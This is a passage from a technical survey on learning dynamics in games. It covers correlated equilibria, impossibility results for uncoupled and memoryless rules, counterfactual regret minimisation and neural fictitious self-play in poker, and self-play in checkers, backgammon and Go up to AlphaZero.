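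Players in a coarse correlated equilibrium can pass up a sure gain in every round. Suppose that two players each choose left or right, and both earn 2 if they choose the same side and nothing if they don't. Each may also take a coin worth 0.5, whatever the other does. Now suppose they both choose left in odd rounds and right in even rounds, and never take the coin. Each earns 2 per round. A best fixed option, such as always choosing left and taking the coin, would earn 2.5 in half the rounds and 0.5 in the others, or 1.5 on average. Neither player has any regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although each would earn 0.5 more per round by also taking the coin.

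The no-regret guarantee does not rule out this outcome, though some no-regret rules would avoid it. Under exponential weights, "left with the coin" scores half a point more than "left" in every round, so the players soon learn to take the coin.

In a correlated equilibrium, no player could gain by replacing one option with another wherever it occurs. Here, replacing "left" with "left and the coin" would gain 0.5 each time, so this play is not a correlated equilibrium. Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained from such replacements. Hartline describes a general method, from Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, for turning any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret. If all players use such a rule, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. An opponent who plans ahead can sometimes earn more against an ordinary no-regret rule than by committing to the best mixed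 strategy and letting the other player respond, but no opponent can do this in the long run against a rule with no swap regret.

Correlated equilibrium is still a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, because it allows the players' choices to depend on each other. Three kinds of result explain why researchers don't expect any learning rule to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

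A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and the no-regret rules above are all uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind converges in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered. The proof does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs. If rules need not be uncoupled, convergence is trivial, because the players could compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

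One of their proofs uses a version of Jordan's game in which three players are arranged in a circle and each wants to choose differently from the next. At equilibrium, every player chooses each of the two options half the time. The third player wants to differ from the first, so the first player's equilibrium probability must make the third indifferent and therefore depends only on the third player's payoffs. A small change in those payoffs can move that probability from 0.50 to 0.51 while the other two players' probabilities stay at 0.50.

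A rule that converges in the changed game must keep the first player still at this new equilibrium. The first player's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep this player still at 0.51 in the original game when the other two are at 0.50. The same holds for every probability near one half. Therefore, if any one of the three players alone drifts away from the original equilibrium, that player has no tendency to return.

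A smooth rule brings players back to equilibrium after any small disturbance only if the eigenvalues of its matrix of derivatives there all have negative real parts. Their sum must then be negative. That sum equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which measure how each player responds to their own drift from equilibrium. Here all three entries are zero, so the rule cannot converge.

The proof assumes that the rule is smooth and deterministic, runs in continuous time and depends only on the current strategies. Relaxing these assumptions makes more possible:

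- **Extra internal state.** According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), an uncoupled rule that tracks more than the current strategies can learn the mixed equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's own counterexample. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, note that some rules of this type converge near any given isolated equilibrium in which every option has positive probability, but that no single one works in every game.
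- **Randomness and memory.** Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. In one such rule, a player repeats their choice if everyone made the same choices in both rounds and their own was a best response, and otherwise picks at random. Remembering a single round is not enough in general.

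The second approach searches at random. If two players with ten options each pick at random, they land on a particular pair of choices twice in a row only once in about 10,000 attempts. Hart and Mansour later proved that the number of rounds any uncoupled procedure needs to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, whereas reaching a correlated equilibrium takes only polynomially many.

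### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

Even when the players know all the payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium may take too long. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two-player games, extending work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou. Problems in PPAD can be reduced to finding the end of a path in a huge network of one-way paths, where every point has at most one way in and one way out. Given the start of one path, another end must exist, but reaching it may take exponentially many steps. An efficient algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium would make it possible to solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

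This limits learning rules because a computer can simulate them. If each round took little computation and the players always got very close to equilibrium within a reasonable number of rounds, the simulation would be an efficient algorithm for finding such near-equilibria. Hartline draws the same conclusion about people, since individuals and groups also turn inputs into outputs by some process.

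The argument depends on the widely held but unproven belief that PPAD problems have no efficient algorithms. It applies only to the hardest games, so a rule could still be fast in most games or in special classes, as no-regret rules are in zero-sum games. A rule could also converge in every game but sometimes take exponentially long. The difficulty does not arise for correlated equilibria, because linear programming finds them efficiently in two-player games.

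### A game without a convergent memoryless rule

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved an impossibility result for every rule, in discrete or continuous time, that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, meaning that the current strategies alone determine the next ones. The result holds regardless of computing time or what the players know about each other, even if they know the whole game.

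The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. The set of all strategy pairs is a solid region with no holes. A rule that steadily drew every starting point towards the loop, while keeping the loop as a whole stable, would have to shrink this region onto the loop without tearing it, which is impossible. Under any rule, therefore, either some starting points fail to converge or the players leave some of the equilibria.

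A loop of equilibria requires a coincidence in the payoffs that almost all games lack. But Milionis and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria, and it covers enough games that randomly drawn payoffs have a positive chance of producing one. In these games, no rule of this kind converges to the strategy pairs from which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their method works for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09. The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness or the history of play, so it does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's random search.

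Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, showed how much the exact version depends on its assumptions. The rule "choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it" converges in every game. The theorem does not rule this out, because it defines convergence to require that all the equilibria in a connected set, such as the loop, be equally stable, and this rule favours one of them. But the rule is no use in practice, because computing a single step is as hard as computing an equilibrium. Each step points along a line through an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes polynomial time.

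They conjecture that this is true in general, and that if every step of a rule is easy to compute and the rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then all PPAD problems have efficient algorithms. This is hard to prove because such a rule might need exponentially many steps, so it would not immediately give an efficient algorithm. They proved the weaker result that if such a rule has an easily computed measure of progress that falls at every step until the players reach equilibrium, then PPAD equals CLS, a class of problems that computer scientists believe is smaller. They also showed that the usual kind of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and only queries its steps, is unlikely to settle the full conjecture.

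## Fictitious self-play in games with hidden information, 2007–2016

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, so Robinson's theorem applies and fictitious play converges. The difficulty is the size of the payoff matrix, because the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), use two small test games to illustrate how quickly the number of pure strategies grows. Kuhn poker has three cards, one betting round and at most one bet. Each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies and a matrix that any computer can solve. Leduc hold'em has six cards, two betting rounds and 288 information sets. This gives more than $10^{86}$ pure strategies, far beyond the many thousands that linear programming can handle.

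A compact description avoids listing the plans by recording, for each sequence of a player's own actions, the product of those actions' probabilities. If a player checks with probability 0.5 and later calls a bet with probability 0.4, that sequence has the value 0.2, regardless of the opponent's actions or the cards dealt. A player's *reach* at a decision is the product of the player's own action probabilities on the way to it. The number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the game, and a linear program can use their values directly. I. V. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, and Daphne Koller and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used it to solve a simplified poker game with 3.9 million information sets. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, has about 319 trillion information sets.

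### Averaging strategies in a game tree

Fictitious play and regret-based methods both need an average of past strategies. In a game with several moves, the average at each decision depends on how likely each strategy was to reach that decision. Suppose a player has used two strategies equally often. The first continues past an early decision with probability 0.1 and then always bets. The second continues with probability 0.9 and then never bets.

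Over 1,000 hands, the player uses each strategy 500 times. With the first, the player reaches the later decision in 50 hands and bets in all of them. With the second, the player reaches it in 450 hands and never bets. The player therefore bets in 50 of the 500 hands that reach that decision, or 10%. Averaging the two betting probabilities directly would give 50%. A player who continued half the time and then bet half the time would bet in 250 hands out of 1,000 instead of 50.

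The correct average weights each strategy's probabilities at a decision by its reach there. Let $\sigma_t(u,a)$ be the probability of action $a$ at information set $u$ under the strategy of round $t$, and let $x_t(u)$ be that strategy's reach. Then

$$\bar\sigma(u,a) = \frac{\sum_t x_t(u)\,\sigma_t(u,a)}{\sum_t x_t(u)} .$$

In the example this is (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0)/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, if players never forget what they have seen and done, every mixture of plans has such a behavioural strategy, which leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities against any opponent.

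### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The no-regret rules for matrix games keep a total for every pure strategy, so they have the same size problem. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) by splitting a player's regret into separate regrets for each information set. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), became the standard comparison for fictitious play in poker.

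For each action $a$ at each information set $u$, CFR keeps the total

$$R_T(u,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(u)\,\big(q_t(u,a) - q_t(u)\big).$$

Here $q_t(u,a)$ is the player's expected payoff from taking $a$ at $u$ and following the current strategy afterwards, and $q_t(u)$ is the expected payoff from following the current strategy at $u$ as well. The weight $\pi_t(u)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead to $u$ when the player always acts to reach it. If that probability is 0.2 and calling has an expected payoff 3 chips higher than the current strategy, the total for calling goes up by 0.6.

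This weight leaves out the player's own probability of reaching a decision because regret is measured against the best fixed plan in hindsight. Such a plan either heads for the decision or avoids it, so the player's own contribution is 1 or 0. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the largest positive regrets at each information set, so keeping these local regrets small is enough to keep the overall regret small.

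Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) uses regret matching, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive total regrets. If the total regrets for folding, calling and raising are −2, 6 and 3, the player next folds with probability 0, calls with probability 2/3 and raises with probability 1/3. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

After $T$ iterations of CFR, a player's regret per iteration is at most $\Delta\, n \sqrt{k}/\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $n$ the player's number of information sets and $k$ the largest number of actions at any of them. The duality gap of the average strategies is the sum of the two players' regrets per iteration, so it also goes to zero. In Kuhn poker, where payoffs run from −2 to 2, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.01 after about 46 million iterations. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018)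 note in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that CFR converges much faster in practice than its bound.

Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to a smaller version of limit hold'em. They sorted the possible card sequences in each of the four betting rounds into ten groups of similar strength and made the players treat all sequences in a group alike. That left 1.65 trillion states and 57 million information sets. Each iteration sampled one deal and updated only the 6,378 information sets that deal could lead to. After two billion iterations, which took under 14 days on four processors, a best-responding opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet (equal to the big blind) per hand.

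That figure covers only opponents who also cannot tell grouped hands apart, and an opponent who can might win more. The indirect evidence was that programs with finer groupings played better. In the full game, the ten-group program beat a five-group version by 0.02 small bets per hand.

### The near-solution of limit hold'em

Bowling and colleagues dropped the grouping. After merging situations that differ only by a symmetry, such as swapping the suits, they still had 13.8 trillion information sets, and storing the regrets and the strategy uncompressed would have taken 262 terabytes. They compressed the numbers and divided the game among 200 machines with 24 processor cores each.

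They also used a variant called CFR+, which resets any negative regret total to zero after every iteration. Under ordinary regret matching, an action that has done badly for a long time is not used again until its total rises above zero, whereas under CFR+ it comes back into use as soon as it does well.

The computation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days. A perfect opponent could win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the resulting strategy. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved" because nobody could reliably detect so small a flaw. Someone who played perfectly against the strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for 70 years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of ending up behind. The result also shows that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

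The regret theorem covers average strategies, but in earlier tests with CFR+ the players' current strategies had also regularly approached equilibrium. In the limit hold'em run, the average strategy was more exploitable than the last iterate, so the team discarded the average and kept the last iterate.

### Fictitious play in the game tree

CFR's success left open whether fictitious play could work at a similar scale. In 2015, Heinrich and colleagues showed how to run it without the payoff matrix. Their method, extensive-form fictitious play (XFP), is called "full-width" because every iteration covers the entire game.

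Each iteration has two steps. The first computes a best response to the opponent's average strategy. Because that strategy is fixed, a program can work backwards from the ends of the game tree, choosing at each information set the action with the highest average payoff over the situations the player cannot tell apart. This takes time proportional to the number of states.

The second step adds the new best response $\beta$ to the player's own average $\pi$, using weights based on reach. With step size $\alpha$, the average at information set $u$ becomes

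$$\pi_{\text{new}}(u) = \pi(u) + \frac{\alpha\,x_\beta(u)}{(1-\alpha)\,x_\pi(u) + \alpha\,x_\beta(u)}\,\big(\beta(u)-\pi(u)\big),$$

where $x_\pi(u)$ and $x_\beta(u)$ are the reach of the old average and of the best response.

There is always a best response that does not randomise, and its reach at any decision is 0 or 1. Where its reach is 0, the average strategy does not change. Where its reach is 1, the less often the old average gets there, the more it changes. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, the average moves 1% of the way towards the best response at a decision that the old average always reaches, but about 50% of the way at one that it reaches only 1% of the time, because there the two strategies have almost equal weight.

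Heinrich and colleagues proved that this process is equivalent to fictitious play on the full matrix. The average strategies therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium in the same games as generalised weakened fictitious play, with the same tolerance for errors in the best responses.

Ebbe Hendon, Hans Jørgen Jacobsen and Birgitte Sloth had proposed an earlier method in 1996. It moved the average strategy by $1/(t+1)$ at every decision, regardless of how likely that decision was to be reached, and has no convergence guarantee in games with hidden information. Heinrich and colleagues ran this method and XFP on Leduc hold'em five times each, for 400,000 iterations per run. The older method gave noisy results, while XFP came much closer to equilibrium in every run.

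XFP shares both the convergence and the speed of fictitious play. Shapiro's bound on the rate is useless for a matrix with $10^{86}$ strategies. Heinrich and colleagues cited Karlin's conjecture as a reason to expect a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, the same as CFR's. The counterexamples to the conjecture from 2025 and 2026 removed that support in general, though the games they use are very different from poker.

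### Learning from sampled hands

XFP still has to visit every state in every iteration, however unlikely the state. In the same paper, Heinrich and colleagues introduced fictitious self-play (FSP), which instead learns from sampled hands. The program needs only a simulator to play in, not a model of the game or its opponents.

FSP replaces the exact best response with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. This works because fixing the opponent's strategy turns the game into a single-player problem. The player's information sets become its states, and the opponent's cards and choices become part of the chance that determines what happens next. Heinrich and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the expected reward of each action at each information set. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the best way to play from hands in which the player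 did something else.

Supervised learning replaces the averaging step. The program records its actions at each information set while playing its best responses, then learns to predict them. In the example above, the record of 1,000 hands would contain 500 visits to the later decision, with a bet in 50 of them, so a model trained on it would learn to bet there 10% of the time. Playing whole hands from each strategy in the right proportions applies the reach weights automatically.

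Learning a new best response from scratch in every iteration would take a lot of computation, but the problem changes little from one iteration to the next. Heinrich and colleagues proved that if a response falls short of the best by $\epsilon$ before an update with step $\alpha$, it falls short by at most $\epsilon + \alpha(\bar R - \epsilon)$ afterwards, where $\bar R$ is the range of payoffs. With a step of 1/1,000, the shortfall grows by at most a thousandth of that range. The learner can therefore start from its previous estimates and only has to make up this increase.

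XFP and FSP each ran for 300 seconds in the experiments. FSP stored its average strategy in a table of counts, without neural networks. Exploitability here is the sum of what best responses win against each player. XFP clearly did better in ordinary six-card Leduc hold'em. It learned more slowly than FSP in a 60-card version because XFP's work per iteration grows with the square of the number of cards, while the number of information sets in FSP grows only linearly.

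The difference was larger in a game modelled on the last betting round of limit hold'em, which has about 10 million states but only about 4,000 information sets. In one version, an expert player supplied realistic probabilities for the hands that each side might hold. FSP's exploitability fell to 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP's was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. XFP did no better with the expert's probabilities than when all hands were equally likely, because it does the same computation either way. FSP's exploitability was more than 40% lower with the expert's probabilities, because its samples concentrated on the likely hands.

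The convergence proof does not fully cover FSP. FSP's updates become correct as the number of samples per iteration goes to infinity, but Heinrich and colleagues left open whether it converges with a fixed amount of computation per iteration.

### Neural fictitious self-play

A table of counts treats every information set separately, so nothing learned about one hand carries over to a similar one. In 2016 Heinrich and Silver replaced the tables with neural networks. Their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), gives each player two networks, each with its own memory. In the Leduc experiments they were set up like this:

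| | Best-response network | Average network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Estimated payoff of each action | Probability of each action |
| Learns from | The rewards that followed each action | The player's own past best-response actions |
| Memory holds | The latest 200,000 moves, from all hands | A uniform sample of up to 2 million actions, from best-response hands only |

Learning and play go on together, in a loop:

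1. Before each hand, the player decides at random which strategy to follow. With probability $\eta$ = 0.1 it follows the best-response network, and otherwise the average network.
2. It stores each of its moves in the first memory, with the reward and the information set that came next.
3. If it is following the best-response network, it also stores the information set and its chosen action in the second memory.
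4. After every 128 moves, it trains each network on random samples from that network's memory.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best-response network's estimate for action $a$ at information set $s$. Training minimises the average of

$$\Big(r + \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the player's next information set and $Q'$ is an older copy of the network that the program refreshes from time to time. Without the older copy, every update would also move the target. This is the deep Q-network method (DQN), which had learned to play Atari video games at a human level.

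The average network outputs probabilities $\Pi(s,a)$, and its training minimises the average of $-\ln \Pi(s,a)$ over the second memory. This average is lowest when the probabilities match the action frequencies in that memory, so the network learns to bet 10% of the time if 10% of the recorded actions at that point are bets.

The two memories differ because the two networks have different tasks. A best response should suit the opponents as they are now, so the first memory discards the oldest moves when it is full. The average should count early and late best responses equally, so NFSP fills the second memory by reservoir sampling. Once a memory with room for $k$ items is full, the $n$-th item overall goes in with probability $k/n$ and replaces a random old one. Each of the $n$ items then has the same chance, $k/n$, of being in the memory. After 20 million actions, a memory of 2 million holds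 a random tenth of them. The average thus moves by ever smaller steps, as in fictitious play.

Each NFSP player mixes its average strategy with its best-response strategy. If both players always followed their average networks, each could learn a best response to the other's average by Q-learning. But neither would play its best response, so the second memory would stay empty and the average could not be updated. If both always followed their best-response networks, each would learn to reply to the other's latest strategy instead of its average.

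Heinrich and Silver call $\eta$ the anticipatory parameter. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the opponent faces $0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,\beta$, where $\pi$ is the player's average strategy and $\beta$ is the player's best response. Since the average is moving towards $\beta$, this mixture forecasts where the average will be a little later. Heinrich and Silver took the idea from Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan, who showed in 2005 that replying to such a forecast can make continuous-time fictitious play more stable near an equilibrium, if the size of the forecast suits the game.

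### Experiments with NFSP

In Leduc hold'em, the network's input was a player's cards and the betting so far, encoded as 30 zeros and ones, with no hand-made features such as card strength. The main network had a single layer of 64 hidden units. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, which XFP typically reaches after about 1,000 full passes through the game. Larger networks did better. Heinrich and Silver's definition of exploitability is unclear by a factor of two, so the two players' possible gains could add up to either 0.06 or 0.12.

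Heinrich and Silver then changed one component at a time. NFSP diverged when the second memory kept only recent actions, which limited the average to the latest best responses, a step back towards iterated best response. With $\eta$ = 0.5, exploitability soon stopped falling. A memory that gave somewhat more weight to recent actions made the results noisy.

Heinrich and Silver also tested DQN on its own by setting $\eta$ to 1, so that the players always followed their best-response networks. A second network recorded the average of their play without influencing it. They tried twelve combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and memory type and reported the best. DQN's own strategy remained highly exploitable, as expected, because it never randomises on purpose. Its average strategy did not approach equilibrium either. They attribute this to DQN players learning from a narrow range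 of situations that changes abruptly whenever their strategies change, while NFSP's players mostly follow a slowly changing average. The comparison suggests that players have to train against the average strategy as well as record it.

Heinrich and Silver ran their full-scale test on limit hold'em, trying nine configurations. The networks had four hidden layers of 512 or 1,024 units and took 288 numbers as input. In the best configuration, the second memory, which held 30 million actions, stored each new action with a probability of at least 0.25 instead of sampling uniformly. As a result, a stored action eventually lasted for an average of 120 million further actions before it was replaced.

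They matched the result against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. For these matches, the player always took the action to which the average network gave the highest probability. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Opponent | NFSP's result |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

NFSP lost narrowly to all three. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and strong human professionals win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. Programs in the top half of the 2014 competition beat one another by up to 50. Heinrich and Silver concluded that NFSP was competitive with superhuman programs, which is fair for these matches. NFSP started from the raw cards and bets, without the years of poker-specific work that its opponents relied on.

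Match results do not show how close a strategy is to equilibrium, though, and Heinrich and Silver did not report exploitability for the full game. Always choosing the most likely action removes the randomness that an equilibrium in poker needs. During training, the version that kept the randomness lost about 50 per hand to SmooCT, while the version without it lost about 20. The strategy that did better in matches was therefore not the average strategy that fictitious play's theorem covers.

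### Where the proof stops

The theorem for XFP requires the errors in the best responses to shrink to zero and the averaging steps to shrink at a suitable rate. NFSP does not clearly meet either condition. A network of fixed size may never represent the best response exactly, its training may stall, and the average network also has errors. The anticipatory parameter adds another error, because players reply to a mixture that is 10% best response rather than to the average alone. Even a perfect reply to that mixture can earn less against the average than a best response to the average would, by up to one ninth of the payoff range. In limit hold'em, the modified memory also stops the averaging steps from shrinking.

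Heinrich and Silver tested some of these departures separately by adding them to XFP, where everything else is exact. With a constant step size, exploitability levelled off instead of diverging, and smaller steps started more slowly but ended with a better result. A step size of 1 turns XFP into iterated best response, which did not converge. In another test, the best-response calculation sometimes used the value of a random action instead of the best one. More noise made the results worse, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level. These tests suggest that fictitious play degrades gradually when its conditions fail, but they were small exact computations and don't guarantee the same for neural networks.

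Brown and colleagues, who built a neural version of CFR, did prove such a guarantee. With enough memory, the players' regret stays below a bound that depends on the size of the network's errors. They reported that their method beat NFSP in limit hold'em and in a shorter game that ends after the second betting round. They also argued that fictitious play has weaker guarantees than CFR and converges more slowly in practice.

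Other comparisons had similar results, with some qualifications. *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (2021) introduced a regret-based method whose exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker was often two to four times lower than that of alternatives including NFSP. But NFSP ran with its software library's recommended settings, while the policy-gradient methods were tuned for each game. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that NFSP improved more slowly at first than two methods that train against a population of stored strategies, but ended with lower exploitability. A large 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues found that methods based on fictitious play did no better than standard policy-gradient algorithms.

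NFSP is probably slow partly because its best responses take a lot of computation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that NFSP and the population methods both depend on approximate best responses that are computationally demanding, and that their speed often depends on the number of strategies in the game. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) focus on the accuracy of the best responses in *Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking*. The bound from 2015 allows a best response to become less accurate after an update, so the error need not fall steadily. They replaced Q-learning with a method based on regret matching, and exploitability in Leduc poker fell faster.

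Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, found that NFSP can be slow even in tiny games. In Matching Pennies, ordinary fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while NFSP needed more than 3,000. In Othello on a 4 × 4 board, NFSP did not approach equilibrium, but a version that found its replies by searching ahead through possible moves did. The failure was probably due to the learned replies rather than the averaging, because Othello has no hidden information, and in such games even iterated best response converges if the replies are exact.

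## Self-play in board games, from Samuel's checkers to AlphaZero and its defeats

Programs for checkers, backgammon, chess and Go have learned by playing against themselves, and in chess and Go they now play far better than any human. This work developed largely apart from fictitious play, and the programs do not compute an average strategy. They can do without one because, in games where players take turns and both see the whole position, each player has an optimal strategy that never randomises. The last iterate can therefore be an equilibrium strategy itself.

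### Backward induction

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move can win at once. With three, either move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five, the player to move can leave three and win. By the same reasoning, the player to move loses exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of three.

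This procedure is called backward induction. Let $v(s)$ be the result for the player to move at position $s$ if both sides play perfectly, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then

$$v(s) = \max_a \big(-v(s_a)\big),$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. In backgammon, the calculation also averages over the dice. Neither player gains from being unpredictable, because an opponent who knows the whole plan still cannot do better against it than $v$ allows.

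The obstacle is the size of the games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly $10^{123}$ possible sequences of moves in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go.

Iterated best response also solves these games, as long as each reply is the best one in every position, including positions that the current strategies never reach. After the first round, both players choose correctly wherever a single move is left. If they choose correctly in all positions with at most $k$ moves left, the next round's replies are also correct with $k+1$ left, because every move now leads to a position that the opponent will play perfectly. A game of at most $d$ moves therefore takes at most $d$ rounds to solve.

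Without the condition, the players can cycle. Suppose the first player can stop the game for a draw or continue, in which case the second player chooses between a winning move and a losing one. The first player should stop. But once the first player plans to stop, the second player's choice never comes up, so planning the losing move is also a best response. The first player's best response to that is to continue, the second player then switches to the winning move, the first player goes back to stopping, and the cycle starts again. Self-play programs learn mainly from positions that arise in their own games, so they can cycle in the same way.

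### Checkers and backgammon

The main programs differed in whom they trained against:

| Program | Game | Opponent during training |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program (1959) | Checkers | A copy with fixed settings, which takes over the learner's settings when the learner wins |
| TD-Gammon (early 1990s) | Backgammon | The latest network, playing both sides |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | An earlier version, picked at random |
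| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | The best version so far, playing both sides |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi | The latest network, playing both sides |

The IBM engineer Arthur Samuel showed in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play checkers better than its programmer after 8 to 10 hours of play. The program scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as how many pieces each side had. The learning player, Alpha, searched several moves ahead and compared the score it found there with its score for the position a move earlier. If the later score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in favour of the earlier position. The opponent, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game.

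When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. When Alpha lost three times, the program set the weight of Alpha's most important feature to zero to get it out of a dead end. Samuel used 16 of 38 available features at a time, replacing those that proved uninformative. Eight years later, his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that an improved program still could not beat checkers masters.

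TD-Gammon replaced the weighted features with a neural network. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how the network estimated the outcome of every position it could move to and chose the best one, for both sides. Let $Y_t$ be its estimate after move $t$. Training changed the network's weights $w$ after each move by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k .$$

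This moves earlier estimates towards the latest one. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. After the last move, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, so the outcome gradually influences the estimates for earlier positions.

TD-Gammon's first network started with random weights, and its early games could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, using only the positions of the pieces as input, it matched Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Adding hand-made features made it much stronger. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Expert players changed their openings after TD-Gammon's analysis showed that a standard way of playing certain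 rolls was inferior.

Tesauro credited the dice with part of this success. Random rolls take the program into a wide variety of positions, whereas in a game without chance it might settle on a "horrible" strategy that does well only against itself, in the few positions it produces, as had already happened in checkers and Go. Experiments by Pollack and Blair support the idea that backgammon is unusually favourable to self-play. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, played it against a slightly altered copy, and changed the weights whenever the copy won. This worked surprisingly well without any of TD-Gammon's learning method.

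### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo began with a network trained on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's move. It predicted correctly in 57% of new positions. The network then improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues had it play randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, to stop it from overfitting to its latest version. After each game, training made the network's moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost.

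AlphaGo's self-play was close to fictitious play, because drawing each opponent uniformly from all past versions amounts to playing against their average strategy. But AlphaGo took only a small step towards a better reply each time and kept the latest network, whereas fictitious play adds a full best response each time and keeps the average.

The self-play network beat the one trained on human games more than 80% of the time. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. But the match version of AlphaGo used the human-trained network to suggest moves for its search, because that worked better. The designers presumed this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. They used the self-play network's games to train another network, which estimated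 who was winning. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. DeepMind (2017) described its progress as a series of small improvements, each of which raised the quality of the games that the next network learned from. The best version so far generated all the games, and a new version replaced it only after winning 55% of the games in a match between them. This test protects against a bad update, but not against cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock passes the test at every switch.

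AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each. For each position $s$, the network gives a probability $p_a$ for every move and an estimate $v$ of the result, between −1 and 1. Training repeats the following steps:

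1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a path of moves from the current position. At every point along the path it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers, the average result of earlier simulations through that move and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to $p_a/(1+N_a)$, where $N_a$ is the number of earlier visits. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.
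2. **Move.** The program plays each move with probability $\pi_a$, the move's share of the visits. Some random noise in the probabilities at the start of the search makes it try unusual moves.
3. **Result.** Both sides play in this way until the game ends, with result $z$, which is 1, 0 or −1 for the player to move at each position.
4. **Training.** The program adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce
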